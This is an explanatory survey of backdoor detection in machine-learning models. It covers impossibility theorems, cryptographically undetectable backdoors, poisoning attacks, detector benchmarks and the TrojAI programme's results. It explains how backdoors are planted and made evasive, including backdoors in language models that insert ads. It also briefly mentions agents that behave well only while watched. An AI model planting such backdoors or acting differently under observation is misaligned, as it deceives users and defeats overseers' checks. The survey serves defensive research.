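Pichler and colleagues calculate how large a training set would have to be for an error of 10%, with $\beta=0.001$. For images of the size used in CIFAR-10, it would need at least $10^{3697}$ images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training. Even a small table of heart-disease records would need at least about 100,000 entries. Pichler and colleagues derive a similar limit for detectors that check individual inputs at run time.

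The count for CIFAR-10 is large partly because it includes every possible grid of pixels, and nearly all of these are meaningless static. The attacker in the proof also does nothing harmful. The "poisoned" examples are clean examples drawn from a smaller pool, so a network trained on them may have no trigger and no target behaviour. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that catches every large change in the training distribution, which is a harder task than detecting every working backdoor.

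Pichler and colleagues also give an example in which the attack does work. Their training set has 150 points in two classes, and their detector projects the points onto one line and tests whether the result looks clean. The attacker, who knows the line, poisons about half of the points by changing their labels and moving them so that the projection looks the same as before. The classifier then learns a different boundary, and the test doesn't detect the poisoning. However, the poisoned points stand out in other directions, so a detector that used a different line could catch this attack.

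A more realistic difficulty is that working triggers can look like ordinary features of the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". Some triggers also arise without an attacker. In a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet data, adding a tennis ball to a picture can produce the answer "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. Nothing in the data distinguishes a planted hat from a natural tennis ball, so a detector has to assume something about what makes a feature a backdoor.

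### Knowledge that restores detection

The most useful knowledge is about the attack. If the detector knows $P_b$ as well as $P_0$ and $\gamma$, it can calculate how probable the training set is under each hypothesis and choose the more probable one. This is the Neyman–Pearson test, and no detector has a lower error. Its error is

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P_0^N,P_1^N\big),$$

where TV is total variation distance, $P_1$ is the mixture in $H_1$, and the superscript $N$ means a whole training set of $N$ examples.

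Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector with the training set and enough clean samples can sometimes do almost as well as one that knows the exact attack. This holds when the possible attacks are limited enough that a program can learn from clean samples alone to recognise data from another source.

Universal detection is also possible when there are few possible examples, because the detector can count how often each one occurs. With ten possible examples, 10% of the data poisoned and $\beta=0.001$, the paper's formula guarantees an error below 10% for a training set of about 27,000 examples. But both results assume the defender has the training set, which the user of a downloaded model usually lacks.

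Practical detectors rely on assumptions about the attack, such as Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger is small, and an attacker can violate these assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the network's output on other examples with the same feature. If the trigger were not the strongest feature, some other feature would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for flagging the weaker one. The assumption leads to a detection method with theoretical guarantees, and an approximate version worked against a range of standard attacks. But a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so finding it does not prove that anyone tampered with the data.

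### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A detector may have all the information it needs and still lack the computing power to use it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company returns a backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change almost any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer.

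"Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can distinguish $\tilde h$ from a classifier $h$ produced by the honest training method. For every program $A$ whose running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter $n$, which works much like the length of a cryptographic key,

$$\Big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\Big| \le \text{a negligible amount},$$

where "negligible" means that the amount eventually shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other such power. In terms of the hypothesis test, the error of every efficient detector is almost exactly 50%.

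In the black-box version, $A$ can only submit inputs and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Without the key, no efficient program can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. But someone who reads the weights may still detect the backdoor.

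In the white-box version, $A$ receives the training data and the complete network, including its weights. This guarantee is much stronger, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for far fewer models. Their two constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer of random features. The malicious trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. One construction assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as some quantum-resistant encryption does. The other assumes the same of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

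Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. In their summary, they state more broadly that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. But when the user can read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues have proved this only for these two kinds of network.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. The result requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range. The more the first layer compresses, the closer the backdoored networks are to honest ones in total variation distance.

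This backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one that produces almost the same output, but it does not make the network give a chosen label. Such pairs also exist in networks without the backdoor, although no efficient program can find them there, so discovering one by exhaustive search would not prove tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

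A user may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. One method from the 2022 paper runs the model on noisy copies of an input and averages the answers. It works if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor with only black-box access. Whether this is possible depends on the pattern of correct labels for the task, which the attacker does not control.

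### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Because a finished model may hide its backdoor perfectly, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the run-time task instead. They define a game for functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an original function $f$ from a known class of functions.
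2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half of the time, and must say which.

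The defender can read the full description of the function and can draw random inputs from $\mathcal D$, along with the function's outputs on them. The defender therefore needs no trusted labels, but does need inputs from $\mathcal D$, which a user without data doesn't have. The trigger must also be random, because hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about

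$$1-c\,d\,\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, and it never falls below 50%. The VC dimension measures flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers.

The defender's winning strategy is to train a new function on random inputs labelled with the suspect function's outputs, then compare the two functions on the input being checked. If the backdoor affects few inputs, the training sample probably contains none of them, so the new function learns the original behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the new functions give a different output from the suspect one.

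Suppose $d$ is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The proof uses about 200,000 examples per sample, and with enough repetitions the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time. If $d$ is a million, the same calculation gives no guarantee. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of parameters, so for a large network the theorem guarantees success only if the backdoor affects extremely few ordinary inputs.

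The general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation are possible, no fast defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles two programs with the same behaviour so that no efficient test can tell which is which. A defender who knew the secret key used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger, so information about how someone made a model can make detection possible here too.

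Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees of polynomial size with uniformly random inputs, the defender needs no samples. The defender follows the input through the tree and rejects any input that ends on an unusually deep branch. Ordinary inputs rarely reach such branches, and a change that affects very few inputs must involve one.

### Ordinary backdoors and claims of universal detection

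According to the hypothesis-testing theorem, every detector has some distribution and attack that defeat it. A detector can still catch nearly all the backdoors that people actually plant, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios. The stop sign with a yellow square is far from their worst case. Clean data would almost never contain such a sign labeled "speed limit", so a defender who had the training set and knew what clean data looked like could spot it.

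The cryptographic results also depend on how the backdoor gets into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If a model can learn the rule that defines a trigger from such labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If no efficient program can learn the rule, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way. The known cryptographic backdoors avoid this limit because the attacker controls something else, such as the weights or the random numbers used in training.

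Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples and a simple rule, the attackers' models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both groups of models stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. But this does not provide a detector for downloaded models, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and the theorem covers reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not discovering whether a model has one.

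A supplier who hands over a finished model controls the weights, so the user cannot rule out a cryptographic backdoor. Any claim that a detector catches every possible backdoor must rely on a restriction, perhaps unstated, on the attack, the data or the kind of model. Even a perfect benchmark score cannot remove that restriction, because the benchmark contains only the attacks its builders chose. The score can support the narrower claim that the detector catches named kinds of backdoor at a stated false positive rate, for a defender with specified access.

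## Which public benchmarks exist for image classifiers, and how easy are they to use?

No detector can catch every possible backdoor, so users need to know how well each detector works on particular kinds of backdoor. Researchers can test this on image classifiers with three types of public resource. A toolkit is software for training your own backdoored networks. A collection contains networks already trained by others. A competition also has a fixed set of test networks, but its organisers withhold the answers.

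### What makes a benchmark easy to use

A benchmark for model-level detectors first needs to include trained networks. If it provides only code, a researcher may have to train hundreds of networks before running any tests. It also needs clean networks, so that researchers can measure false positives. These should have the same architectures, training data and training method as the backdoored ones, because otherwise a detector may pick up on differences unrelated to the backdoor.

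Users should be able to look up each network's trigger and target label so they can check that the backdoor works and score detectors that try to recover the trigger. A fixed split between training and test networks stops researchers from tuning a detector on the networks they use to score it. Someone also has to keep the download links working and the code compatible with current software.

The benchmark must also be a manageable size, and running time is often a bigger problem than disk space. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Neural Cleanse took about 30 minutes per network on one graphics card. At that speed, 1,000 networks would take about three weeks.

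### TrojanZoo: one set of conditions for many attacks

TrojanZoo is a toolkit that runs attacks and defences on the same networks and image datasets. It describes each trigger by its shape, size, position, pattern and transparency, so a user can give several attacks the same kind of trigger. It calculates six measures of an attack and ten of a defence.

The original papers on two attacks, TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor, used different triggers, datasets and networks. Pang and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with a faint 3×3-pixel trigger, and TrojanNN succeeded on 91.5% of triggered images and Latent Backdoor on 100%. On ten ImageNet classes, with a faint 7×7 trigger, both success rates fell to about 11%, close to chance. Of the seven attacks tested on those classes, only IMC, which optimises the trigger and the network together, still worked, succeeding on 97% of triggered images.

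A comparison of detectors shows why the buyer's task and the auditor's need separate tests. ABS looks for neurons that strongly favour one class, then searches for a trigger that activates them. Pang and colleagues compared it with Neural Cleanse on the anomaly index, whose usual threshold is 2, and on the overlap between the recovered trigger and the real one, which is the number of pixels the two share divided by the number that at least one of them covers.

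| Attack | Anomaly index, Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index, ABS | Overlap, Neural Cleanse | Overlap, ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 3.02 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| TrojanNN | 2.69 | 4.16 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 2.48 | 4.10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 2.67 | 8.45 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Latent Backdoor | 2.12 | 2.88 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| IMC | 1.66 | 3.15 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

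ABS has a higher anomaly index than Neural Cleanse for five of the six attacks, but it recovers the trigger less accurately for four. Pang and colleagues suggest that ABS relies on the single most abnormal neuron, while the real trigger may involve several. The results are averages over ten networks per attack and include no values for clean networks, so they don't show whether ABS's higher scores would come with more false alarms.

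STRIP did far worse in TrojanZoo than in the tests by Gao and colleagues, who reported almost no missed triggers. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 7% of inputs with a BadNets trigger, compared with 91% for Latent Backdoor and 99% for IMC. STRIP relies on the trigger dominating the blended images, and stronger attacks produce such triggers, so an attack that is better at changing the classifier's answer can be easier to catch.

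Pang and colleagues assume that the defender has received a finished network from someone else. They therefore leave out methods that clean a training set, and use Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures only to filter incoming images. But a researcher using their toolkit has complete control, and can choose the trigger, use all the data and design an adaptive attack against a particular defence.

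Pang and colleagues write that they released their models along with the code, but the repository's instructions start by having the user train a clean network, then attack it, then run a defence. The program discards the results unless the user adds an option to save them. According to the *ain-soph/trojanzoo* record on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks software projects, the code last changed in August 2024 and had 14 open issues that November. TrojanZoo is therefore useful for studying a new attack, but much less convenient for someone who just wants to run a detector on existing networks.

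### What BackdoorBench's 8,000 evaluations contain

BackdoorBench began as a similar toolkit and later added trained models. The 2022 version of *BackdoorBench* tested eight attacks against nine defences, and also without any defence. It used five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, four datasets and five architectures:

$$8 \times (9+1) \times 5 \times 4 \times 5 = 8{,}000.$$

The 8,000 evaluations are therefore not 8,000 backdoored networks. There are 800 combinations of attack, poisoning rate, dataset and architecture, each with ten results.

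The numbers of methods differ between versions of both toolkits, so a paper that uses one should state the version.

| Version | Attacks | Defences | Evaluations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanZoo, December 2020 | 12 | 15 | |
| TrojanZoo, 2022 | 8 | 14 | |
| BackdoorBench, 2022 | 8 | 9 | 8,000 |
| BackdoorBench, 2024 and 2025 papers | 20 | 32 | 11,492 |
| BackdoorBench code repository, November 2025 | 16 | 28 | |

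The December 2020 version of TrojanZoo by Pang and colleagues had the clean-label and hidden trigger attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested, but the 2022 version has neither.

The 2024 version of *BackdoorBench* implements 20 attacks and 32 defences, but evaluates only 12 attacks and 16 defences. Testing these in every combination with five poisoning rates, four datasets and four architectures would give 15,360 results, but at least a quarter are missing. Some combinations are impossible, such as a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 for an attack that poisons only one class.

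Most of these defences remove a backdoor or filter poisoned examples. The 2024 version classes only two of the 32, one of them Neural Cleanse, as methods for deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The leaderboard is therefore of little help to a buyer choosing a model-level detector. One of its measures for removal is the defence effectiveness rate,

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{clean}})+1}{2},$$

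where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ are the falls in attack success rate and clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 0% but clean accuracy from 90% to 10% scores 0.6, although it has ruined the classifier. Most defences scored well against BadNets, while Blended remained hard to remove on all four datasets. A defence paper that tests only BadNets may therefore make its method look too good.

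### When more poison makes a backdoor easier to remove

*BackdoorBench* tested every defence at five poisoning rates. Without a defence, attacks generally succeed more often as the attacker poisons more data, but after some defences the attack success rate drops sharply at the highest poisoning rates. Separate papers, each using its own rate, would probably have missed this pattern.

One example is an attack on CIFAR-10 that keeps the correct labels. The defence, ABL, sets aside 500 examples that the network learns unusually quickly, then trains the network to forget them. At a 5% poisoning rate, all 500 were clean, so the backdoor remained, but at 10% all 500 were poisoned.

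Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images also worked better at 10% than at 5%. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored network classified 99% of those images correctly at the 5% rate but only 92% at the 10% rate. *BackdoorBench* attributes the difference to how well the network already fits clean images. If it fits them almost perfectly, further training on them hardly changes its weights.

This example may have a simpler explanation. The attack alters only images of the target class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so at a 10% rate the network is never trained on an unaltered image of that class. The 2022 version examines three defences in detail and uses an attack of this type as the example for each. The effect may therefore be weaker for attacks that poison images from many classes. A researcher who tests only at 10% could still overestimate a defence, since a real attacker can choose a lower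 rate.

### BackdoorBench's trained models

In the BackdoorBench model zoo, a user chooses a dataset, architecture, attack, defence and poisoning rate, then downloads the trained network. According to the repository, each file also contains the poisoned training and test images, which the buyer of a finished model would not have. Researchers can use the same file to test poisoned-sample detection, trigger recovery or a run-time filter, but they must decide which parts of it each method may use.

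The benchmark's weak point is its supply of clean networks. The repository offers some for download, but the 2024 evaluations need only one for each of the 16 combinations of dataset and architecture. Sixteen would be far too few to measure a low false positive rate, so a user who wants to test a model-level detector would have to train hundreds more in the same way.

The user also has to check that each backdoor works. In the 2022 tests, several attacks, including BadNets, failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3. With the basic training method, this architecture reached only 65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without an attack. If a network from a failed attack is labeled "backdoored", a detector that correctly classifies it as clean will be scored as wrong.

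BackdoorBench has had more upkeep than TrojanZoo, but its links have not been stable. By November 2025, the repository had replaced a broken link to the models. The 2024 version of *BackdoorBench* lists backdoorbench.com as the project's website, and the 2025 journal version lists a different address. The licence forbids commercial use, which may rule out the toolkit for a company that sells a detector.

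### Odyssey and Universal Litmus Patterns: thousands of finished networks

A large collection of clean and backdoored networks suits model-level detection better. Edraki and colleagues released Odysseus, a set of 3,460 image classifiers, about half of them clean. They trained more than 1,000 on each of three datasets (handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10), using four architectures per dataset. They kept a backdoored network only if its accuracy on clean images was close to a clean network's, for example within two percentage points.

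The collection has 47 trigger patterns, as well as colour filters that alter the whole picture. Patches usually cover 1% to 3% of the image and can appear anywhere in it. The backdoors also differ in how they change labels. In the many-to-one type, every triggered image gets the same label. In the many-to-many type, the new label depends on the original one, so the same trigger might turn a 3 into a 7 and a 5 into a 1. A third type mixes the two and leaves some labels unchanged.

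This variety makes Odysseus a harder test for detectors such as Neural Cleanse, which look for a single target label, because a many-to-many backdoor has several. But the collection has no weakly poisoned networks. Edraki and colleagues altered 15% to 20% of the training images because lower rates made the attacks less reliable. A detector's score on Odysseus may therefore overstate how well it would detect a backdoor when an attacker alters only 1% of the images.

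Edraki and colleagues also describe 3,600 networks released with Universal Litmus Patterns, the method that classifies networks by their outputs on artificial images. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but they share a single architecture, so they can't be used to test whether a detector works across architectures. Because each trigger works on only one source class, which it changes into one target class, the collection also puts the ordinary version of Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage.

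Both collections save the user months of training and include the clean networks that BackdoorBench mostly lacks. A detector can use the networks' weights, clean images from the public datasets and, optionally, the other networks in the collection as labelled examples. However, the published description of Odysseus does not specify a fixed group of test networks, so two research groups could divide the same download differently, and their scores would then not be strictly comparable.

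### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition with fixed training, validation and test networks. The organisers trained 8,000 networks for its detection and analysis tasks, using small convolutional networks for digits, wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and vision transformers for traffic signs. The triggers were random patches or faint patterns over the whole image. The organisers made these backdoors harder to detect than standard ones.

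Altogether, 193 teams joined and 70 submitted results. The table gives the organisers' best baseline, which was Neural Cleanse each time. The other baselines were Meta Neural Analysis and, except in the trigger task, ABS.

| Track | Networks | Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,000, half backdoored | Tell backdoored from clean | AUROC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
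| Target label | 2,000, all backdoored | Name the label that the trigger produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger synthesis | 2,000, all backdoored | Mark the trigger's place and shape | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round | 1,000 digit classifiers, half backdoored | Tell backdoored from clean | AUROC | 0.603 | 1.00 |

In a separate evasive track, teams created backdoored networks that the organisers' detectors could barely distinguish from clean ones. The organisers then used one team's method to make the networks for the final round. The winners of that round ranked every backdoored network above every clean one, although the baseline detectors did little better than chance. So a backdoor that evades well-known detectors may be easy to detect with a new one.

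Finding the trigger was much harder than detecting the backdoor. The overlap measure is the same as in TrojanZoo. If the marked area is the same size as the real trigger, an overlap of 28.4% means the marked area covers about 44% of the trigger. Mazeika and colleagues trained the networks to behave normally when an incorrect trigger was present, so the low scores probably don't come from teams finding other patterns that worked equally well.

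The near-perfect detection scores depend on generous access to networks and data. Teams received the networks' weights and 1,000 labelled training networks, about 250 for each image dataset. They could also use the original clean images, but had no images with triggers. The rules forbade training more backdoored networks, so that teams with more computing power would not have an unfair advantage. The organisers relied partly on trust, but also checked the winners' code.

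The Exness team won the detection track by calculating summary statistics for the weights in each layer and training a simple model to predict from them whether a network had a backdoor. Most winning teams used different methods for different datasets and architectures, so a score of 0.9998 doesn't predict how well detection would work for a user who has downloaded one unfamiliar network. Neural Cleanse did not need the labelled networks, which may partly explain the gap.

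The clean and backdoored networks may also differ in ways other than the backdoor. The organisers made each backdoored network by training a clean one further. Unless the clean networks received similar extra training, a detector that reads the weights could be responding partly to the extra training.

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge supplied no new training networks for the final round because they wanted to test how a change in the attack affected detectors that teams had already built. The change was limited, because the round used only digit classifiers and the same range of triggers and target labels as before.

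### Which of them still work in 2026?

The data from the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) are fairly easy to handle. All 8,000 networks take up more than 60 gigabytes, but they can be downloaded in parts. The detection-track download, which includes the test networks, is 23.7 gigabytes and would take about half an hour at 100 megabits per second. The final-round file is only 851 megabytes.

The Trojan Detection Challenge closed in October 2022, but its trigger-synthesis page was still online in January 2026 and its detection data page in February 2026. The organisers withheld the test labels during the competition, so anyone who wants to repeat the official test should first check that they can get those labels. A new experiment can still use the labelled training networks, but its scores would not be directly comparable with the winners'.

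| Benchmark | Trained networks | Clean networks for comparison | Fixed test networks | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanZoo | The user trains them | The user trains them | No | Code last changed in August 2024 |
| BackdoorBench | Yes, with poisoned data | Few | No common set for model-level detection | Repository online in November 2025, with a repaired model link |
| Odyssey | 3,460 | About half | None specified | Download unconfirmed for 2026 |
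| Universal Litmus Patterns | 3,600 | Included | Unconfirmed | Download unconfirmed for 2026 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 8,000 | 2,000 | Yes | Data page online in February 2026 |

The Challenge is the best starting point for comparing model-level detectors, because it has many clean networks and a fixed test set. Odysseus has a wider range of triggers and label changes, but its download may not work. BackdoorBench is the better choice for methods that need poisoned images or try to remove a backdoor. The US government's TrojAI programme has published more networks, for text as well as images.

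All five benchmarks use public image datasets, so their users have plenty of clean samples. The Challenge expressly allowed teams to use these samples, and BackdoorBench also supplies the poisoned training images. A detector therefore earns no higher score for working without data. To test what someone could do with an unfamiliar downloaded model, researchers would themselves have to withhold the images and labelled networks, and report exactly what each detector received.

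## What did the US government's TrojAI programme find?

TrojAI ran detectors on hidden models, so teams could not study the ones used for scoring. The programme built 19,264 models, more than twice as many as the Trojan Detection Challenge, and covered text, games and malware detection as well as images. In most rounds, the best detectors had an AUROC above 0.9. But teams had to rework their methods for each new kind of model, and in the last round on language models no detector did much better than guessing.

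### Why the programme tested finished models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme focused on finished models and did little work on finding poisoned training examples because, according to Reese and colleagues, buyers can rarely inspect a model's training data. It also left out backdoors built into a network's architecture, because a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design.

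TrojAI's detectors could use clean example inputs along with each model. ODSCAN, a detector for object-detection models, started from a few clean images, while a detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used only the model's weights. Teams also received practice models labelled as clean or backdoored. A high TrojAI score therefore applies to a user who has clean samples, similar models of known status, or both.

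### One round, from download to leaderboard

For each detection round, the organisers normally divided the models into a public training set, a hidden test set and a hidden holdout set. In February 2021, these held 1,007, 288 and 288 image classifiers. A team's entry went through these steps:

1. The team downloads the labelled training models and builds a detector that takes one model and returns the probability that it has a backdoor.
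2. It packs the detector into a container, a single file with all the software the detector needs, and shares the file with NIST through Google Drive.
3. NIST's server, which checks for new entries about every ten minutes, copies the container to an isolated virtual machine with one graphics card and no network connection.
4. The detector examines the hidden test models without help from its authors.
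5. The server compares the probabilities with the correct answers, posts the scores on a public web page and sends the logs to the team.

Teams could first try their container on a few public models to find software errors. For an official result, the container also had to be able to retrain the detector on a new set of similar models.

NIST kept the test models private because the programme aimed to develop automatic detectors, and people who could inspect the models might find triggers by hand. But teams could submit detectors about twice a day and adjust them after each score. NIST used the holdout models to check whether these adjustments had tailored the detectors to the test set.

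The early rounds ranked detectors by cross-entropy, and the leaderboard also showed the Brier score and AUROC. If $p_i$ is the detector's probability for model $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, then

$$\text{cross-entropy}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big],\qquad \text{Brier score}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A detector that always outputs 0.5 has a cross-entropy of about 0.69. The target in early rounds was half that, or 0.345, which a detector would reach by always giving the correct answer a probability of 71%. A detector that gives every backdoored model 0.52 and every clean one 0.48 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its cross-entropy is 0.65. The later switch to AUROC therefore rewarded detectors for ranking models correctly, even if the probabilities they gave were poor.

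### From traffic signs to language models

The table includes the sets that the organisers built for testing repair methods.

| Kind of model | Dates of the sets | Models | Example of a planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 to June 2024 | 6,790 | Misreading a traffic sign |
| Text analysis | March 2021 to August 2023 | 6,882 | Giving a review the wrong rating |
| Object detection | August 2022 to February 2023 | 918 | Missing an object |
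| Cybersecurity | December 2022 to December 2024 | 2,568 | Misclassifying a file or network traffic |
| Reinforcement learning | July 2023 to October 2024 | 1,912 | Walking into lava in a game |
| Large language models | April to October 2024 | 194 | Adding an advertisement to an answer |

In the early image rounds, the organisers pasted traffic signs onto street photographs and used a coloured polygon as the trigger. A model could have up to four triggers. Some worked only on one class of sign, in one part of the picture or in one colour. To teach a model to react to the polygon only on the right class, the organisers also put it on other signs and kept their correct labels. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole picture, which defeat detectors that look for a small patch.

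Object detectors draw a box around each object they find, and a trigger could delete, add, move or relabel a box. In one example, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still find the others. In a reinforcement-learning round, a game-playing agent avoided lava unless it saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, which made it walk into the lava. This pattern can occur in the game by chance, so an attacker doesn't have to tamper with the agent's input.

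The organisers also looked for agents that learned by themselves to behave well only while someone was watching. They found none, although they could easily plant such behaviour.

The number of public training models fell from 1,000 in the first round to 11 in the last language-model round. The organisers wanted detectors that work with few examples. The models grew to as many as nine billion parameters, and the 194 language models take up a quarter of the collection's 3.3 terabytes.

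### Scores for weight analysis and trigger inversion

This table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach, with a dash where they report none. The weight-analysis column includes the linear classifier by Huster and colleagues.

| Round | Public training models | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
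| Images, August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 | – |
| Images, December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 | – |
| Images, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 0.94 | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 192 | 384 | 0.92 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 | 0.92 | – |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 210 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
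| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Images, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 120 | – | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Lava game, July 2023 | 238 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | – | 0.97 |
| Random lava game, August 2023 | 222 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
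| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for larger models. Where both columns have scores, neither trigger inversion nor weight analysis is better in every round. Trigger inversion did much better in the February 2023 object-detection round, which mixed several datasets and architectures, but weight analysis did better on images in September 2022.

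The trigger-inversion column also includes methods that don't search for a trigger. In the lava games, a team led by the research institute SRI measured how strongly each part of the scene influenced the agent's decisions, and found that only clean agents reacted against lava. In the language-model round, BAIT, a detector from a team led by Purdue University, searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. Without these results, the evidence for trigger inversion comes mainly from image models and ordinary text models.

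Trigger inversion had to change to work on text, because an optimiser can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue team, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The optimiser adjusts these probabilities to find words that are likely to belong to the trigger. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. On 3,839 text models, its AUROC was about 0.9.

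Detectors also had to be fast. In August 2022, they had ten minutes to check each object-detection model, but several existing methods needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, another Purdue method, took a few hundred seconds. It started with all the boxes in an image and soon narrowed the search to the most promising ones.

ICSI's weight detector examined all the PDF classifiers in about ten minutes, but took 34 hours to examine the object detectors from February 2023. It was also less accurate on larger models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, but they caution that larger models also give a classifier more features to learn without giving it more examples.

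Detectors also had an advantage when the organisers fine-tuned many models from one source, because a detector could look for unusual changes from that source. Training each model from scratch removed this advantage, so the organisers did so where feasible. Trigger inversion could also depend on labelled models. The accuracy of TopoTrigger, an SRI method for images, rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of models used to train its final classifier.

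Some late rounds were difficult for every team. In the August 2024 round on Windows malware, the five best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.72. But results did not worsen steadily over the programme, since the best detector in a driving simulation round that October reached 0.999.

### Did the detectors fit only the models they had seen?

Reese and colleagues looked for two kinds of overfitting in the February 2021 image round by comparing scores on the training, test and holdout models. Detectors often did better on the training models, and one team's second to fourth entries did very well on those models but poorly on the hidden ones. Scores were not noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models, so repeated entries had apparently not tailored the detectors to the test set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reached the same conclusion for the first round, after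 several teams also met the target on the holdout models.

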